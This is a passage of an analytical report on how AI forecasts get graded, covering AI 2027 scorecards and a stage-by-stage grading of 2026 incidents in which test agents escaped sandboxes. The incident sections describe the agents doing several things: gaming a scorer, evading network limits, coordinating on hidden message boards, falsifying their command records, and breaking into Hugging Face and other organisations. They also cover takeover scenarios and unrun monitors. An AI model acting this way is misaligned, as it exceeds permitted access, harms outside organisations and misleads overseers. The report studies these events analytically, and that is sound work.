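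The government can't use these estimates as easily to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Participants suggested that many current methods, like Carlsmith's calculation, in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. If the government's limit were $1 billion of expected damage a year and nine scenarios added up to $600 million, the scenarios left out could still take the total over the limit.

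## How partial successes come to be presented as full ones

Most people never see the ranges and assumptions behind a forecast. They next hear about it when someone, usually the forecaster or an admirer, announces that it came true. Such an announcement can make a failed forecast look like a success even if every sentence in it is true.

### Six ways to claim a success

In an invented example, a forecaster writes, "In 2027, AI agents will escape from a laboratory, seize 100,000 computers and do $1 billion of damage." Agents do not escape until mid-February 2028. They hold 16,000 computers, which appear under 110,000 internet addresses, and engineers remove the agents before they do any measurable damage. As worded, the forecast failed at every stage. The table shows how the forecaster could defend it.

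| Move | What the forecaster says afterwards |
|---|---|
| Counting easy items | "I also said that agents would improve and that criminals would use them. Both happened." |
| Loosening the wording | "By 'seize' I meant getting past the security of a lot of machines." |
| Substituting a measure | "The agents turned up at 110,000 addresses." |
| Excusing a missed date | "I was six weeks out." |
| Narrowing the scope | "I was talking about companies with poor security, and I described those very well." |
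| Omitting the failed stage | "I predicted the escape." |

Some of these statements would belong in any fair account, since an escape six weeks late is much closer to the forecast than no escape. But when the forecaster excuses the late date to count the trigger as correct, cites the number of addresses to count propagation as correct, and doesn't mention the damage, the listener hears of a complete success.

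Written resolution criteria make it hard to change a forecast's wording, measure, date or scope, but someone can still pad the list with easy items or leave out a stage when describing it later. Readers need a baseline for each item and the complete list of stages to catch this.

### Hindsight bias and Tetlock's defences

People also sincerely misremember their forecasts. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

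Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over nearly twenty years. He found that they later overstated the probability they had given to what happened, and understated the probability their opponents had given. Suppose a forecaster gave an escape by AI agents a 40% chance, a rival gave it 20%, and the escape happens. The evidence favours the forecaster by 2 to 1. If the forecaster remembers saying 70%, the ratio appears to be 3.5 to 1, and if they also remember the rival saying 10%, it appears to be 7 to 1.

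When their forecasts failed, these experts rarely concluded that they had misunderstood how the world works. Tetlock recorded seven of their defences in a 2005 book. Some experts said that the conditions for their forecast had never arisen, and some blamed an outside shock. Others said that they were "just off on timing", that something improbable had happened, or that politics is too chaotic to predict. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was safer to overestimate a danger such as the Soviet Union than to underestimate it.

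The seventh defence was to claim that the forecast had been "almost right". Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the August 1991 coup nearly succeeded. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

Any of these defences may be correct in a particular case. But it is suspicious that experts used them mostly when they were wrong, and that those who were right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. An expert who counts a prediction as almost right because it came true two months after its deadline should also count one that came true two months before its deadline as almost wrong. Tetlock also tried adjusting the scores to give some credit for the defences. This narrowed the gap between the better and worse forecasters, but only extremely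 generous adjustments closed it.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In a 1999 book, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of them, rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. Adding the first two groups gives 86%, the figure his admirers usually repeat.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, wanted people with less at stake to judge the same chapter. He divided it into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided.

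Differences between the two scales explain a little of the gap. Kurzweil's has three grades of correct and one of wrong, while the volunteers' has two of each. His "essentially correct" grade also covered predictions that looked likely to come true within a few years, so a prediction could miss its date and still count as correct. But the "entirely correct" group alone makes up 78% of his list, so the labels can't be the main reason. He and the volunteers must have read many of the predictions differently. The book's claim that dictation software would produce most text by 2009 was plainly false, but many other predictions used words such as "common" or "widely", which graders can interpret very differently.

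A rate of 42% may be a good record for detailed claims made ten years ahead, but nobody can tell without comparing it with other people's predictions for the same year.

### Schiff and the dollar

The stockbroker Peter Schiff warned on American television in 2006 and 2007 that house prices would crash and cause the economy to crash too. Other guests laughed at him. After the crash, a compilation of these appearances, "Peter Schiff Was Right", became popular online.

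Schiff had also predicted what would come next. He expected foreigners to stop lending to the United States, the dollar to collapse and prices to soar, and he advised clients to buy foreign shares and gold. In 2008 frightened investors bought dollars instead. The dollar rose against most currencies, foreign shares fell even further than American ones, and many of his clients lost heavily. Schiff said that the collapse had only been delayed, but it didn't come in the following decade either, and inflation stayed low. (Gold did more than double between the end of 2008 and 2011.)

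He correctly warned about housing when most economists did not. The compilation left out the later stage of his forecast, which mattered more to anyone who followed his advice. A client who had heard only about the housing forecast would have had good reason to trust him with their savings.

### How Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled *AI 2027* with dates and numbers so that people could check it, and two of them then published what they had got wrong. They deserve credit for doing both, which few scenario writers attempt.

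For the February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each number for 2025 into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half that speed. The table shows some of the comparisons. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI models fix bugs in real software.

| Item | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
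| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 65% was one of several defensible totals. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median, which would have made the most flattering headline, is 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central than what AI can do, so they combined the results by category, which gives 58–66%.

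Another result depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours a person would need. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. The lower one is arguably the fairer score, since the graph is what most readers saw.

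Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's descriptions more leniently, judging most of them to be on pace. One passage describes the written rules that companies train their models to follow. The two admit that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out, and they call it an easy prediction.

The favorable grade for a passage about biological weapons is more doubtful. The scenario said that a late-2025 model could offer "substantial help" to terrorists designing them. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels for biology. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. Such precautions are weak evidence that the models have the ability, and the trial with 153 beginners found no benefit from the AI of mid-2025. Another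 reader asked why descriptions of the fictional model Agent-1 counted as mostly correct when, according to the group's own graph, no real model could yet do such long tasks.

The scenario also predicted that models in everyday use would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which Lifland and Kokotajlo listed as a possible counterexample. They also noted that a footnote excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and that users had provoked some of Grok's. The footnote was in the original scenario, so citing it did not narrow the prediction after the fact.

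### Later gradings

In July the two raised their figure to about 75%, calling the analysis preliminary. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70–90%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August one leaves out the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress was slower than predicted. Dropping expired predictions makes sense when estimating the current speed of progress, but they belong in any assessment of how accurate the scenario was.

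The scenario's worst miss in August was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the possibility that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader replied that people who follow AI closely would have that impression anyway. One of the group agreed that, other things being equal, people should trust the measure chosen beforehand over his impression. He also thought it might have been better to exclude the category, because public awareness doesn't speed up AI progress. Excluding it is reasonable for predicting dates, but it would remove the worst miss from the scenario's record.

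A single figure for pace can also make a failure look like a delay. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the merger would be due around the end of 2026, so it could seem only slightly late. But it may never happen, and the August update rightly called that part of the scenario more of a miss.

By November the group's view had changed again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even with the most aggressive author's settings. The speed-up therefore counts in favour of the 2025 scenario but against the August 2026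 model, and a fair record has to include both results.

The estimate of 1.7 may be too high. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. By his calculation, a survey at OpenAI implied a factor of about 1.3.

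### "Substantially vindicated"

Some readers judged the scenario more generously than its writers did. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 forum post, called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and only weeks late.

One of these predictions was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. By then the test's makers had replaced it with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September. A commenter pointed out that the tests were different, and that one older model had scored 28% on the original and 36% on the replacement. The commenter guessed that the best score on the original was nearer 56%, which would mean that progress had been 46% slower than predicted. The post's author answered that another system, OpenAI's Operator, had scored lower on the replacement, with 31% compared to 38% on the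 original. Both examples are correct, so there is no simple way to convert scores between the two tests. The author did add a note about the change and a newer result of 70% from early October.

For SWE-bench Verified, the post used a score of 82%, close to the predicted 85%. Claude had reached that score by making many attempts at each problem and selecting the best. The commenter doubted that this counted, and calculated that even if it did, progress had been a third slower than the scenario predicted. The author accepted that this item was behind schedule but didn't consider a delay of 25–33% significant.

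Another commenter objected that the scenario came out in April 2025, so even a committed sceptic's forecast for August would probably have been almost as accurate. A third, who doubts the scenario as a whole, said their own expectations for the period up to the start of 2027 hardly differed from it.

A survey of forecasters provides a baseline for some of these items. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents expected a best SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the total revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. So *AI 2027*'s error on SWE-bench was common, while its revenue forecast was unusually good. The post mentioned the SWE-bench comparison but not the revenue one.

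The group's reputation also rests on a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021, about the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right," and then, "Okay, not literally all". Anyone who repeats only the first sentence leaves out some misses that Alexander went on to list. The scenario placed American limits on chip exports in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda had not appeared.

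### Four percentages from one tracker

An independent tracker covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. Its author reported that 27 of the 53 were confirmed, ahead or on track. The same results could also be summarized as 14 of 53 confirmed, or as 26 of 53 behind, emerging or not yet testable.

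| What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | Those 27 plus the four behind | 87% |

Only the first row consists entirely of things that happened as predicted. "On track" is itself a forecast, and "ahead" means the predicted date was wrong, though an error in that direction should worry people more. The tracker also has no category for predictions that turned out false, so the worst rating a prediction can get is that it has fallen behind. Each prediction does have a page giving the evidence on both sides and what would change its status.

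### AI 2027 by stage

The next table sorts the predictions by stage.

| Stage | In the scenario | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | Test scores, revenue, computing power, hacking skill, the race between companies and with China | Mostly slower than predicted, with some hits and clear misses |
| Trigger | No extreme unprovoked misbehaviour in everyday use in 2025; in 2027, an AI secretly works against its developer | One possible counterexample in 2025; the rest not yet due |
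| Propagation | The misaligned AI shapes its successor and gains influence over companies and governments | Not yet due |
| Societal outcome | AI kills nearly everyone in one ending; in the other, people keep control | Not yet due |

Nearly everything that anyone has graded belongs in the first row, and so does the acceleration at Anthropic. The 65% and the 75% are therefore figures for how fast AI and the industry around it are developing. They contain no information about how often AI systems deceive their developers, or whether anyone could stop one that did. (The escapes of July 2026 came too late for the February grading.)

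The predictions about misalignment will be harder to grade, even when their dates arrive. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that nobody can yet measure a model's alignment the way they can measure its coding ability. Other predictions should become clear sooner, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether AI would begin improving itself rapidly in 2027.

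### Half credit and conflicting scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which it later grades. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit, and it would be 67% if every partial were called a success.

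How partials are scored matters most in the latest year, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if a partial counts as a miss, 45% if it counts as half a hit, and 70% if it counts as a full hit. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a condition, for instance because a different company did it or the amount was too small. Scoring it as half a hit is arbitrary, and none of the three rates accounts for how hard the predictions were.

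The writers are stricter about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked the prediction a miss in 2019 and kept that grade, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They also never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they warn readers to be suspicious of the partial successes because they grade their own predictions.

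People judging the same forecast can disagree about how badly it missed. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was plausible and that governments would race to build it. A scorecard from March 2026 called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest estimate was $60 billion. A reader thought that missing by less than a factor of two was not so bad, and the scorecard's owner softened the wording.

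A second scorecard, from the middle of the year, included a different failure. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall far behind, but Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best. Of the eight predictions graded, three were on track, this one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. Revenue wasn't among the eight, though it was behind the forecast according to the accompanying text. Counting it as a miss would have raised the number of failures from one to two.

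The second grader did adopt a useful rule for vague passages. He graded them on what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, even when another reading was easier to defend later. He also wrote that if the gap between free and private models grew beyond 18 months for two generations in a row, that verdict would go back to "open".

### When one failure sinks the whole forecast

Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and call an entire forecast false because one part or one date was wrong. They can do this with almost any detailed scenario, because a long list of claims will usually include a false one, even if each one is likely. The scenario as a whole then didn't happen, but this shows very little about the other claims.

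Dates are the easiest part of a forecast to criticize, partly because scenarios built by choosing the most likely next step tend to predict events too early. Progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*, and that year the group moved its own estimates to later dates. Given the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026, it was too hasty to reject on that basis the idea that AI would speed up AI research. Similarly, the State of AI team's prediction about chips missed in 2019, but a reader who then dropped the subject would have been badly prepared for the export controls of 2022.

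The complaint that AI forecasts are mostly hype has also held up poorly in recent years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He includes himself among those who underestimated it. He says readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. This is useful advice for adjusting the next promise, but a six-month promise that took 18 months, three times as long, shouldn't be counted as a success.

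A failed prediction matters more when other parts of the forecast depend on it. China's failure to merge its AI projects weakens the part of *AI 2027* in which fear of a rival pushes an American company to take risks, but it has little bearing on whether a model trained to do AI research would deceive its developers. Aschenbrenner's mistake about free models was more damaging, according to the second scorecard, because much of his advice depended on it. He wanted governments to protect the leading companies' secrets, but that gains only a few months if anyone can soon download a model nearly as good. A reader disputed this, saying that free models were still too far behind the best to make an arms race less urgent.

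## Grading the AI incidents of 2026 by stage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and within weeks several commentators announced that an old forecast had come true. Applying the three sample questions about escaped agents to the July incident, with 2027 changed to 2026, shows how much of the forecast scenario took place. The answers can't be used to score anyone's forecast, because nobody had written the questions before July.

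### The break-in, day by day

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

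The best account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to analyse about 1,300 agents' transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. Information about the extent of the intrusion comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

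| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents get round the limits on internet access and set up a message board inside a shared software store |
| 9 July | Agents take over another organisation's application on the cloud service Modal |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there |
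| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC, while others reach further into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July | Agents take control of a computing cluster at OpenAI, whose security staff receive an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with some of its safeguards switched off.

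Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they could have submitted the flags at once.

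### Trigger: May or July?

The trigger question resolves Yes. Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for far longer than the required hour, and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw.

The date is less clear, because the July agents weren't the first. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on web pages it couldn't open tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking through the software store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff decided the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next few days, wiping the messages, and then resumed testing.

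If the trigger is the first departure from authorised limits, it happened in May. A grader could also treat 8 July as a new trigger, since OpenAI had by then closed the routes it knew about. A forecast of an escape by the end of June would be right under the first reading and wrong under the second. The May date seems better, because the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use, so the July escape wasn't independent of the earlier events.

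### How far it spread and what stopped it

The answer to the propagation question is clearly No. A Yes requires 100,000 computers, in at least ten organisations, on each of seven consecutive days. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its users' data. Even if each worker was a separate computer, the threshold is about 2,400 times that number. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents also used accounts on four other online services, which brings the total to about five outside organisations. The agents had access to other organisations' systems for about five days.

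A propagation forecast would get a Yes if its threshold were a serious break-in at one other company rather than a botnet. The agents crossed OpenAI's boundary, took full control of at least one Hugging Face machine, and went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

In the event tree for an escaped agent, the July incident passes the first branching point, because the developer didn't stop the agents in time, and ends at the second, because outside defenders contained them. But Hugging Face's defenders deserve only part of the credit, because most of the agents had stopped more than a day before the lockout, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The agents were also losing interest in Hugging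 Face, because they had found nothing there that helped them fool the scorer.

The agents weren't trying to collect computers either, so the figure of 41 is weak evidence of how many they could have held, which was the subject of Amodei's warning.

OpenAI's defences failed partly because it didn't run its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

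The events after 13 July are a good argument for a waiting period before anyone declares an incident contained. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to take over a research cluster at OpenAI. If the effects didn't worsen again after that, a fourteen-day waiting period would have ended on 2 August. The sample question assigns surviving copies to the original escape, but it needs another clause to cover new agents that use old keys.

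### Harm and reaction

Because the propagation question resolves No, the outcome question is void. Even if it were graded, the harm was far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, took credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or services. Even a combined clean-up cost of $50 million, a figure invented for comparison, would be a twentieth of the damage threshold. The 180-day window from 8 July runs until 4 January 2027, so damage from the stolen data could still count, though nothing suggests that the total will come close to the threshold.

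OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The pause may have cost more than the break-in. Because the pause was a precaution, the panel would report it separately under the sample rules.

The political reaction was much larger than the harm. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists a letter in which 30 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI 23 questions, a cyberdefence pledge by over 100 companies, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI, and a Senate investigation. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported.

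None of this is a societal outcome in the sense used here. A lawsuit may be expensive for OpenAI, but it is a response to the incident. If responses counted, a forecaster who predicted mass harm could claim success because the prediction had alarmed Congress.

Attention is also a poor guide to harm. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to do about three-quarters of the work and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. This was worse than the Hugging Face incident in July, but few people in AI policy noticed. The essay suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because the AI companies said it was important. Despite the harm it did, the Mexican attack doesn't support forecasts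 about misaligned agents, because the AI was doing what a criminal asked.

### Other escapes

Once companies started looking, they found more cases. The table gives those with enough detail to grade.

| Incident | Made public | Spread | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack the software service RubyGems, about two months before Hugging Face | 11 September | One service | OpenAI says the agents did only "benign tasks" |
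| OpenAI agents make about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, May and June | 4 September | One website | None that anyone has measured |
| Claude models enter real companies' systems during tests, from April | 30 July | Three organisations | A malicious package ran on 15 outside systems |
| Agents take unsanctioned actions in tests at the UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Several real targets | No evidence of any |

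80,000 Hours also lists attacks on a gym booking website and an Australian government health site, and it found no significant damage from any of these incidents. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. Meta reported one in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The two earliest OpenAI cases became public last. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but the RubyGems attack became public only about four months after it happened. A panel grading the year's escapes on 1 August would have wrongly concluded that Hugging Face was the first outside organisation the agents attacked.

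The Claude cases are harder to classify than the July attack. The staff running the tests told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but left them connected by mistake. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that the instructions set no limits on access. A panel would have to decide whether "you have no internet access" is a limit or a false description. Claude's reasoning in one run supports treating it as a limit, because the model noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then decided that the setting was staged. Anthropic later judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

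IST considers a case from the British institute the most worrying. An agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent was allowed to use the internet in that test, so the trigger was the deception and the attack. A single person, the maintainer, stopped the attack before it spread by refusing the code.

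By the autumn, triggers were fairly common. Models from at least four companies had entered systems they had no permission to use. Several of these cases also crossed an organisation's boundary, but none is known to have reached ten organisations or caused harm near the threshold.

### Who saw it coming?

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to claim that events had matched a forecast. On 16 July it wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, in which criminals or spies use AI to attack. OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. People then began to cite the same event as confirmation of a different forecast, in which AI escapes its developer. The description "AI agents hack a company" is too loose to distinguish the two forecasts.

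In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo (2026) wrote that this was "exactly what doomers predicted". Doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and by his account they had said that an AI would try to escape its sandbox (a closed test environment) and succeed. He concluded that their other predictions had become more likely, including that AI would copy itself across the internet and try to neutralise humans. But he lowered his overall estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because people finally seemed to be reacting.

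An early text supports him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thought experiment about a paperclip-making AI Pueyo cites, described a takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A confined AI persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out, spreads to more computers, and eventually strikes at humanity. The passage covers all three stages, and the hacking closely matches what happened in July, but Bostrom gives no date, probability or threshold for any stage.

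Pueyo was also writing before METR's findings came out. He describes a single AI that went to Hugging Face for the answers to its test and apparently got them. The investigators found hundreds of agents that already had the answers, were looking for something else, and never found a general way to fool the scorer.

IST's title makes the strongest claim to knowledge. Its earlier work consists of two exercises and a report. In the exercises, held in April and June 2025, participants acted out a loss of control at a leading AI company. The report, from February 2026, sorts incidents by warning level, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of human control. IST concluded from the exercises that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Events in July supported this, since OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents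 out. This counts as a success for IST, though its conclusion concerned the defences more than the AI.

The scale classifies incidents but doesn't predict that any will happen. IST put the summer's cases at Level 2, which requires an incident to move from testing into production. The agents broke into production systems, but they were still taking a test, so another grader might put the same cases lower.

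Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a full story in which a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide. The story's three chapters, "Realization", "Expansion" and "Ascension", correspond roughly to trigger, propagation and outcome, and the plot includes a global pandemic. Astral Codex Ten noted in a review that the book presents this scenario, with suitable caveats, as one example of how disaster could happen. The events of July could therefore neither confirm nor refute it as a whole.

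*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book's publication, describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, coordinated in secret and went on to hack other companies in July. These events resemble the first part of the Sable story, but the agents' reasoning differed from Sable's in a way that matters a great deal for safety. Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of ordinary language, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by AI in Context, which made a video version of the story. The July agents reasoned in words and left them on record, which is how METR could find out what they had been doing.

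Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, tried a more systematic check. He had Claude read several documents that the AI safety community had written before 2015, and asked it how accurate they were and which claims were most clearly false. Claude judged that a chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Bostrom's book were both mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would be like. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argues that AIs with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Claude found that people had since observed some of these drives, in systems unlike those Omohundro expected.

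Asking for the false claims as well as the true ones is good practice. But Muehlhauser says he hasn't checked the results, and an AI with information about the events of 2026 can easily interpret a vague passage from 2006 as predicting them. There is also a conflict of interest, because one of the documents is a 2013 conversation among five people, including Muehlhauser and Amodei, whose company makes Claude.

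| Earlier text | Trigger | Propagation | Societal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | General tendencies, no event | None | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI talks or hacks its way out | Spreads over the internet | AI strikes at humanity |
| IST, 2025 and 2026 | Loss of control at an AI company | Warning levels | Highest warning level |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | AI turns against its developer | "Expansion" | Pandemic, and everyone dies |

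All of the 2026 claims rest on the trigger column, with a little support from the next one.

The incident surprised even an investigator who had expected trouble of this sort, which suggests that it didn't exactly match what people like her had predicted. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had worried about AI takeover for years, and she listed five things she got wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, but found 1,200 working together. She had taken reports of "notes" between agents for something minor or accidental, but found several active message boards. She had wrongly thought that the agents wanted the answers. She was also surprised at how willingly agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and at how hard they worked to falsify their own records.

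Cotra still found it more alarming than she had expected. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In this report's terms, the trigger had happened and propagation had begun, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance that remained. She also expected that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast has a clear date, but like Amodei's warning it concerns an ability, so an adjudicator would need a test to resolve it.

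### Stunt, old news or ordinary cheating?

Some sceptics dismissed the incident as marketing, but the evidence that it was real is very strong. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, announced it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then locked away the model and delayed its own research. METR took no payment for its investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and let OpenAI remove confidential details. OpenAI's first statement, an apology, called the incident "unprecedented" and mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", so the company may have been trying to present a bad event favourably.

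Digital Spirits, writing in early August, argued that little about the hack was new. Chinese state hackers had automated 80–90% of the work in several operations by November 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise says that the attacker's moves were familiar and that its speed and autonomy were new. After April, predicting another escape took little insight, because simply assuming that what has happened once will happen again would have worked as well. But a footnote in the Digital Spirits essay acknowledges that the use of a previously unknown software flaw was new and serious. The essay also appeared before METR described the scale of the agents' cooperation, which has no known precedent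 outside OpenAI.

The most useful objection is that misbehaving is different from evading human control. A student who breaks into a school office to cheat on an exam has broken the rules but isn't trying to overthrow the school. Whether the forecast counts as a success for July therefore depends on which of the two the forecaster had in mind as the trigger.

| Possible trigger | Did it happen in July? |
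|---|---|
| Agents exceed their operator's limits | Yes |
| Agents from separate runs cooperate without permission | Yes |
| Agents falsify records of their actions | Yes, in small tests |
| Agents set out to deceive their human overseers | Not shown |
| Agents resist humans who try to shut them down | Not shown |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. About 7% of the transcripts contained steps where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the automated scorer. The same technique would mislead a person reading the records, and it did affect the copies the investigators used, but misleading people doesn't seem to have been the aim. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, some noted that their access had stopped working and waited.

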